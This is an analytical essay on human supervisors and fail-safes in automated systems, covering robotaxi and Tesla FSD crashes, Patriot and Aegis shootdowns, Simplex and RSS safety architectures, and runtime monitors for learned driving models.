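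Nine days later, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo at about 2:35 in the morning. The driver told police that FSD was on. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*, the police's preliminary review found that the man stepped directly into the path of the car, which was travelling at about 70 mph. The car braked and swerved left but still hit him. The published account doesn't establish whether the software or the driver braked and steered. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop, even with an instant response, so an excellent supervisor might have failed too, and complacency may have had little to do with this crash.

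Avride, a robotaxi company that works with Uber, placed safety monitors in its cars. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones) counts 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas. All happened under human supervision, and they caused property damage and one minor injury. The cars changed lanes improperly, responded poorly to other vehicles and hit stationary objects, including a rubbish container. Only one report noted that a monitor had tried to intervene.

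Avride's monitors may catch more than one error in 16, because the list leaves out the crashes they prevented by braking in time. If they had prevented 300 other crashes, they would have caught about 95% of the dangerous errors, and the list would be the same. In some of the listed crashes, another driver turned into the robotaxi, so the monitor may have had little chance to prevent the crash. A monitor's late attempt to take control may also have gone unreported. To judge the monitors, NHTSA would need a record of every time they took control, along with the miles driven.

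### What Hawley found in Patriot crews

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to study the 2003 shootdowns. He wanted to know how a crew could be vigilant at the right time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide.

Hawley's team blamed the people who had designed the crews' job much more than the crews themselves. Engineers had automated what they could and left the crew to override the rest, without closely examining whether a crew could do this. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's known weakness in classifying tracks, but never tested that assumption. After the 1991 Gulf War, it also reduced crews' training and experience. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and routine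 staffing often put inexperienced people in key positions.

As a result, Hawley argues, having a human at the controls meant little. If the crew doesn't know enough to question the machine, the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. He had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is reporting praise of his own work, but he gave the warning eleven years before the shootdowns, which makes it better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards.

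Between the two shootdowns, units tried to give themselves a second chance to check each target. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. To prepare for a possible engagement, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor shot down the Navy F/A-18.

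An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was unfair and had judged the officer with hindsight. Under the improvised safeguard, an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and the safeguard relied on someone remembering this under pressure.

### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis to see how much the organisation matters when the technology is similar. Aegis has modes much like the Patriot's, including one that fires unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, while the Navy preferred to have people decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors helped identify a track even when the system could have done so alone, whereas a Patriot engagement depended largely on two people in a van.

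Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. A 1991 Navy training manual, by contrast, warned that the IFF equipment might well be faulty, and told crews who got no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so the Navy's scepticism did not always protect an unidentified aircraft.

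An organisation can make the same kind of machine more or less automatic in practice. Comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis can't show which approach is safer, because the Patriot faced ballistic missiles that left little time for discussion, and each system has had only a handful of disasters. After 2003, the Army moved towards the Navy's approach. It tested a new coordination centre, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, where more people could assess a target before a unit fired. Hawley reports that crews in the test still committed simulated fratricides far too often. He thought their training had been inadequate, so the result is weak evidence about the centre itself.

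### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's data showed that the aircraft was climbing.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner was transmitting a civilian code, but the crew still had to decide what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues therefore probably go too far when they write that Aegis had correctly identified it as civilian. One operator also reported a military code, but the recordings didn't show the airliner transmitting one. The control room's large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

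The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. Fogarty's investigators thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

This was close to the opposite of automation bias. More trust in the machine's data could have saved the airliner, and a general rule to be sceptical of automation would not have helped. The crew needed to check their belief against the altitude readings, but the displays made this difficult in the few minutes they had to act. An arrow beside the track showing whether it was climbing or descending might have helped more than another person with authority to stop the launch. Expectation misled the crew of the Gettysburg in a similar way in 2024.

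### Which remedies have evidence

Attention monitoring can keep people's eyes on the road. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when an operator looked away for several seconds. It also put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, though it had no crash data on how well they worked. More than 23 minutes before the crash, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds, which these changes would very likely have caught.

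But in the experiment by Victor and colleagues, 21 people crashed while looking at the obstacle, which shows the limit of such monitoring. A camera can detect whether a driver is looking, and perhaps whether the driver is asleep, but not whether the driver expects to have to brake. Companies should therefore use attention monitoring but not treat a driver who looks attentive as a reliable backup.

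The evidence that training helps is weaker. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a demonstration in which Patriot crews practised with expert instructors, using a method meant to build judgement rather than drill routines. He reports positive results but gives no figures. Units could later buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which he considered more important. It also moved people between jobs before they had the several years operators need to become competent. In 2017, Hawley wrote that instructors now taught crews to question the system's labels, but that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations outside their training.

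The 1993 cockpit experiment suggests a more specific method, which is to regularly show supervisors the automation failing. Patriot crews can see these failures in a simulator. Car owners would need something similar, because written instructions did not prevent crashes on the test track, and nobody can safely deliberately introduce errors in a car on a public road.

Slowing the engagement has the clearest reason to work, because it gives the supervisor more time or makes a missed error less harmful. Armed Forces Journal reports that after 2003 the Army added a Patriot setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing until a human explicitly consents. This improves on keeping launchers on standby, because readying a launcher no longer fires it.

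If the system needs the crew's consent to fire, the crew may not have time to give it, especially in a large ballistic missile attack. Requiring consent therefore makes most sense against aircraft, where Army doctrine already demands it. The requirement doesn't prevent an error when the crew accepts a false label from the system. Hawley warns that operators can also cause failures by trusting the system too little.

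In cars, lower speed reduces the harm when a supervisor reacts late or misses an error. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 mph instead of 45. With one second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 49 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 20 metres from 25 mph. Low speed also limited the harm from Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature, which moves a car around a car park at walking pace while its owner supervises by phone. The cars hit parked vehicles, garage doors and gates, often early in a session when the owner's view or awareness was limited. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026, partly because the crashes were rare and minor, with no reported injuries.

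Removing the supervisor forces engineers to design for the machine's own failures. Uber could suppress emergency braking only because it had assigned that job to the operator. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. They have no permanent steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, so passengers cannot take over in the ordinary way. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified the cars as meeting federal safety standards. The launch does not show that the cars are safer without a driver. Remote assistance can also reintroduce human error, as happened when an agent wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin.

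Whether removing the human supervisor helps depends on how good the machine is by itself. A driver who catches 98% of a car's errors is a disappointing safeguard, but removing that driver would make harmful errors fifty times as common. If the car errs once every 10,000 miles, harmful errors would go from one every 500,000 miles to one every 10,000.

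## Fail-safes in cars

A car with no human driver has to detect its own faults and bring itself to a safe state. In an ordinary car, the driver feels the brakes soften, looks for a gap in the traffic and steers onto the shoulder. A Level 4 system needs hardware and software for each of these steps. The steps can also go wrong, as in October 2023, when a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the road during a manoeuvre designed to reduce risk.

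### From a fault to a stopped car

The car first has to detect that something is wrong. Its computers typically send each other a regular signal, and a short silence counts as a failure. Software also compares readings that should agree, such as the speeds of the four wheels. These checks are good at finding broken parts but poor at finding errors of competence, because a working camera and computer can still mislabel an object. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, the absence of hardware failures and bugs, from nominal safety, which is sound decisions by a fault-free system. It warns that a car can have the first without the second.

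Next, the car has to decide how serious the fault is. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability the car had left. The scale appears in the engineering firm Exponent's technical investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Degraded state | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything; the fault is harmless | Work until the end of the shift |
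| 2 | Drive, with stricter limits if needed | Finish the trip and return to base |
| 3 | Drive less well than it should | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Drive on its backup system | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Little more than brake | Stop quickly in its lane |

In the last three states, the car parks with its hazard lights on and waits for staff to collect it. The parked car is then in a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this term overstates the car's safety, because the SAE standard requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest achievable risk.

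Stopping in a fast lane can be very dangerous. Exponent cites research showing that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 65 mph, a driver who then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 118 to 147 metres to stop, which is farther than dipped headlights usually reveal an unlit object. The shoulder is much safer, but the car can reach it only if it can still steer and check the lane beside it.

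NHTSA (2024) found no crashes or injuries in the cases it examined where Cruise cars stopped and could not continue. It concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights make it easy to see. Crash and injury counts exclude other harm, such as the delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car.

### Keeping the car working until it stops

A lift is fail-safe because its brakes clamp when the power fails, but a car at speed cannot enter a safe state immediately. From 65 mph, a gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared takes about 15 seconds and 210 metres. The brakes, steering, power supply and at least one computer must keep working throughout the stop, so they have to be fail-operational.

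If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still brake and steer by using more force. A driverless car can't rely on this backup, so its engineers have to provide a second way to brake, a second way to steer, a second power supply and a second computer. They also have to route the wiring so that one fire or severed cable cannot disable both a system and its backup.

Suppose a computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and an equally reliable backup then has to run for one minute to stop the car. If the two fail independently, the backup has a 1 in 600,000 chance of failing in that minute, so the car loses both about once in 6 billion hours. If instead one failure in 100 disables both computers, perhaps because they share a cooling pump, the car loses both once in a million hours, or 6,000 times as often, and adding a third computer on the same pump would barely help.

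Identical software is one such shared cause of failure. Two computers that run the same program on the same sensor data calculate the same answer, even when it is wrong. Comparing their answers can reveal a damaged chip, but not a programming mistake or a gap in the training data. If Uber's car in Tempe had carried a second copy of its software, that copy would also have discarded the pedestrian's tracking history. Software from a separate team is better protection, although two teams may still misread the same requirement or find the same scenes difficult.

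Arguments for redundant sensors also depend on independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, and aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving. If each subsystem made a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, independent errors would coincide in only one hour in a billion. This calculation is attractive to a developer, who can feasibly record 32,000 hours of driving but not a billion. But, as with cameras and radar, even a few shared errors would make the true rate of coinciding errors far higher.

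### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also back up complicated software with something much simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally operates the machine. If a monitor detects that the machine is about to breach a safety limit, a switch gives control to a verified safety controller. In one system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the safety controller performs a single fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings and pulling up.

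The monitor has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor switches slightly before the machine leaves this set, because the machine keeps moving between checks.

For example, a car approaching a stationary truck at 20 metres per second, with a safety controller that can brake at 4 metres per second squared, needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the complex controller might be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car could be 2 metres closer and slightly faster by the next check. The monitor should therefore switch to the safety controller at about 53 metres. The car can then stop in time whatever the complex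 controller does before the next check, so nobody has to prove anything about that controller.

The switching rule is the hard part on a real road because there are many moving objects. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing time and caution. Engineers can work out a formula in advance that the car evaluates almost instantly, but a formula that covers every case may make the car brake far too often. The car can instead check its particular situation as it drives. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) does this by calculating everywhere the car could be in the near future. The safety controller takes over if that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

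The car also needs a rule for when to switch back to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. Designers usually require some extra margin before switching back, because a car that returned to the complex controller at exactly the distance where it had left it might alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

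A simple fallback may also drive badly, but a more capable one may be impossible to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks made during operation can replace that verification. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

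Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have served as a rough Simplex-style fallback in the Tempe crash, had Uber's system not disabled it. An emergency brake is easier to test than a whole driving system because it has so few functions. But like any Simplex monitor, it still has to locate the obstacle.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules that such a monitor could enforce. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The simplest rule gives the distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

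*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* is the speed of the front car.
- *t* is the rear car's response time, from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until it brakes.
- *a* is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- *B* is the most braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

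Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at 8 or less. During the response, the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs up to another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs at least 25. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which the rear car would cover in two seconds at its original speed. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

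The proof covers the worst case that these limits allow, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates and then brakes as gently as allowed. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and *d* is just large enough to keep it above zero at the end. If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car has to begin braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A rear car that always does this will never hit the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies versions of the rule for cars going the same way and for cars meeting head-on.

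Choosing *B* still takes considerable judgement. If the front car might brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises from 40 to 45 metres. If it might stop instantly, as though it had hit a wall, the distance is 65 metres. Longer gaps are safer in the worst case, but normal traffic would be impossible if every car kept them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

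### What the guarantee assumes about perception

The formula takes the positions and speeds of both cars as given. When the paper turns from the rules to the design of a planner, it first assumes that the car perceives its surroundings perfectly, and leaves sensing errors for later.

Small errors in the software's measurements can cause a crash. If the rear car measures the front car's speed as 22 metres per second instead of 20, the formula gives a distance of 35 metres, which is 5 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the stationary front car at nearly 15 mph, even though its software had followed the rule exactly. If the software fails to detect the front car, it will not apply the rule.

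The response time must also include the time the software needs to recognise a danger. Half a second may be realistic when a car follows another in clear weather, but in Tempe more than four seconds passed between the first radar detection and the first prediction of a collision. In the worked example, raising the response time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds increases the safe distance from 40 to 73 metres.

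The rules also have to account for people and vehicles hidden from the car. A car that always expected the worst of them would have to crawl past every parked van, so RSS lets it assume that hidden road users behave reasonably, for example that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly run out. RSS therefore offers only a limited guarantee. If everyone follows the rules, nobody crashes, and a car that follows them should not cause a crash. It may still be in one, since a car closely surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves.

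### Monitors for learned driving models

These ideas have become more useful as companies and researchers turn to end-to-end models, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or a driving command. Such a model is far too complicated to verify the way engineers verify a brake controller. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most of the public evidence for the safety of these models is better benchmark scores, and expects that practical systems will need a monitor around the model.

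In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested a safety guard that uses five rules, covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering, to work out which commands are safe. If the driving model's command is unsafe, the guard replaces it with the nearest safe one. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance much like the one in RSS, but applies it only to objects close to the car's planned path, so the car does not brake for every vehicle parked at the kerb. In simulation, the guard raised the task success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, without any retraining.

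These large gains from a few simple rules suggest that the model often had the information it needed but acted on it badly. The guard is less likely to help when that information is wrong, because it gets much of its data about the scene from the network it is checking. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard may miss them too. To reduce this problem, the designers made the guard respond to any solid radar return on the planned path, whatever its class. This could catch an animal or debris that the network has never learned to recognise, but the planned path still comes from the network.

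Another approach is to replace a bad plan with a better one. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which has a structure similar to Simplex, uses a verifier to check the learned planner's proposals and switches to a separate recovery planner if none passes. This is more useful than braking when a car has to get round an obstacle. *DriveSafer* (2026) uses safety rules both to train the model and to choose its path. It reduced catastrophic failures on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, by 48%.

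Other monitors try to predict when a model is about to fail. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) found that a monitor without access to a model's internal calculations can predict failures better than one that reads them. Advani scored monitors by how often they rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. For a planning model called VAD, a monitor that read the internal calculations scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, its driving instruction and the planned path scored 0.924. A failure meant a planned path with a large average error, so few of these failures may have been crashes.

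Even a monitor that scores 0.924 would raise many false alarms. In the bell-curve model of false alarms and missed detections, if it caught 80% of failures, it would also raise an alarm in about 12% of harmless moments. If one moment in 1,000 leads to a failure, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Such a monitor could reasonably make a car slow down a little or collect data for its engineers, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency stop.

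Some newer models also produce a written description of their planned manoeuvre. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the planned path matches this description. If the text describes yielding but the path has the car accelerating, the system has a fault. But the check can miss the error when the model has misunderstood the scene, because the text and the path may then agree and both be wrong.

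### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent used the Cruise car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

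| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
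| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put it into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. It also suggested that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. It calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

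The dragging is harder to excuse. Cruise's software selected the car's response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred, and a frontal impact with a person would have triggered an emergency stop. Just before this impact, however, the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view of the woman, leaving only her raised leg visible. The software used a track that did not match her real position and placed her at the side of the car, so the car pulled over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

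The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so a spare computer or a spare set of brakes would not have helped. The fail-safe worked as Cruise had designed it, but it relied on incorrect information about the accident.

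The car's wheel monitoring finally stopped it. The body of the woman under the car was resisting its movement, which made one wheel rotate differently from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability, without recognising that a person was under the car. The car then took three seconds to stop, although hard braking from its top speed in the manoeuvre would have taken about half a second. Koopman notes that without this intervention the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

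A remote assistance worker connected within about five seconds of the impact and could see that the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until the worker had connected and it knew where every nearby pedestrian was, including anyone under the car. He suspects that public anger over robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. He offers little evidence for this, but he is right that safety should have come before clearing the lane, because a needless wait holds up traffic for a few minutes, while moving with someone trapped underneath can kill them.

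On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, their collision detection software could make a car try to pull over when it should have remained stationary.

Cruise cars also sometimes braked too hard. NHTSA collected 7,632 instances of hard braking, appropriate or not, and found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten reported crashes. Four of these injured people outside enclosed vehicles. In August 2024, Cruise issued another recall because its software could brake unexpectedly when it mispredicted the path of someone following closely or responded to a danger that wasn't there. Uber had delayed emergency braking in its test cars because it feared the same kind of false alarm.

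### The power cut of December 2025

Asking a person before moving would have helped in the Cruise crash, but it works only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and that Waymo cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

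Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed. During a power outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. So many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

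A small increase in demand can produce a backlog like this quickly. Suppose 50 people each answer one request a minute. If 40 requests arrive every minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, each of which may be blocking a junction, and a car that joins the queue will wait six minutes.

Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution when a single car meets a broken traffic light, but it failed across many cars during the power cut because the same event confused them all and they depended on the same group of remote assistants. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the assistants deal with each car separately.

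Waymo's account omits how many cars stopped and for how long, so the 7,000 successful crossings do not give a failure rate. It lists no injuries, but a driverless car that blocks a street during an emergency can do harm that its sensors do not record. San Francisco officials had asked residents to stay off the roads so that emergency crews could get through.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency procedures. The cars will presumably send fewer requests, which should prevent a similar backlog but also removes a human check from some of the crossings where the software is least certain. That trade-off is reasonable if the cars handle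 dark junctions well. This would be easier to judge if Waymo published how often its remote assistants had told a car not to go.

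## Fail-safes in air-defence weapons

Unlike a driverless car, an air-defence weapon may have no safe state to fall back on, because firing can kill a friendly crew and holding fire can let a missile through. Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew in two incidents in 2003. At Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery that was switched on and searching the sky never fired at an incoming Iraqi Scud, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

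### A rounding error at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. When the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be at the radar's next look. It then calculated a small region around that position, called a range gate, and ignored everything outside it. If the object appeared inside the gate, the software confirmed it as a Scud.

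The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the software converted into seconds. One tenth is an endless fraction in binary, as one third is in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, and cutting off the rest caused an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The error accumulated over 36,000 ticks an hour for as long as the system stayed on.

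| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Data from Israeli batteries showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would happen after about 20 hours. These figures imply a gate about 275 metres wide. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate was nowhere near the missile. (The distances assume a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second, which is faster than the 3,750 mph that GAO gives elsewhere. At the lower speed the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

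A slow clock should not cause this by itself. The software needs the time between two readings, and if both are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction. A common explanation, which GAO does not discuss, is that programmers had earlier improved the conversion in some parts of the code but not in others, so the software was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

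The Israeli data reached the Army's Patriot project office on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and the office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, because the Patriot was originally meant to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and move every few hours. At Dhahran, the battery stayed in place to guard an air base. The new software arrived there on 26 February, the day after the attack.

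Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Three restarts a day would have left the battery off for at most four and a half minutes daily, and neighbouring batteries could perhaps have covered for it. Instead, it spent about 80 hours switched on but unable to track a Scud. A rule to restart every eight hours would have been an excellent fail-safe, and the Army already had the figures it needed to write one.

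The crew had little chance of noticing the fault, because a battery that searches the wrong place finds nothing, just as it does when the sky is empty. American commanders had also decided against using external data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Data from Israeli recorders revealed the fault.

A working clock would have given the battery a chance, though perhaps a poor one, to intercept the missile and save the soldiers. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) cites a congressional panel that concluded in 1992 that Patriots had shot down no more than four of 47 Scuds.

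### Hold-fire orders and their exception

Commanders normally control an air-defence unit with one of three standing orders. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at objects it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Moving from free to tight to hold reduces false alarms and increases missed threats, much like raising a classifier's threshold, but a commander can make the change by radio in seconds.

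Even the strictest of these orders allows self-defence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado in March 2003 fired under that exception. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports the inquiry's finding that the crew had followed the self-defence rules in force at the time. The software had mislabelled the jet as an anti-radiation missile, so the restriction that should have protected it no longer applied.

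Reserving automatic fire for missiles has the same weakness, since it also relies on the label. The inquiry wanted to improve the labelling. It thought programmers should have based the limits for anti-radiation missiles on what Iraq was known to have, which would have made them much narrower, instead of on the many types available worldwide. With narrower limits, however, the software might not recognise a missile that Iraq had acquired secretly.

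Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The jet had just begun its descent, and the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. The inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, whereas Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute could have waited for several more radar readings and still had time to fire.

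If an anti-radiation missile is real, waiting could get the crew killed. Their only other option is to switch off the radar, which removes the signal the missile is following. This is the closest thing a battery has to a safe state, but some missiles store the location of the signal's source. With its radar off, the battery also cannot detect ballistic missiles, which leaves the people it protects exposed.

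### A second way to identify an aircraft

The battery could send encrypted IFF queries (Mode 4) and unencrypted ones (Mode 1), which all coalition aircraft used. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded, possibly because its communications were poor. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

They may have made no difference, because the inquiry also concluded that the Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which could have stopped both modes from working. Using two modes guards against a problem with the codes, but both depend on the same transponder. A report from a radar plane that had tracked the jet home would have been a more independent check, but this battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

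The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed. Ground staff had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered a query during the mission. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but it could not help a crew who thought theirs was working. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore recommended that a controller query every aircraft after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a warning in the cockpit. Both measures cost little compared with an aircraft, and they reveal the fault while the crew can still act on it. The cockpit warning should also reveal a failure that happens after the controller's query.

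The Defense Science Board also asked for safe return corridors. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, but the procedure had been written without considering where the Patriots were or which way their missiles could fire. Planners therefore have to agree on a corridor with the air-defence crews as well as the pilots, and update it whenever a battery moves.

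### Stopping a missile in flight

Crews can sometimes correct a mistake after firing. US doctrine includes an emergency order, called "hold fire", to stop an engagement under way and destroy any missile already fired. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second reaches a target 20 kilometres away in 20 seconds, so someone has to realise within that time that the target is friendly. If the crew aborts a shot at a hostile missile, they may not have time to fire again.

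The crew that shot down the Navy F/A-18 in April 2003 had little reason to abort, because the false track they were firing at looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley explains that the Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile near the false track's predicted position and found the jet instead.

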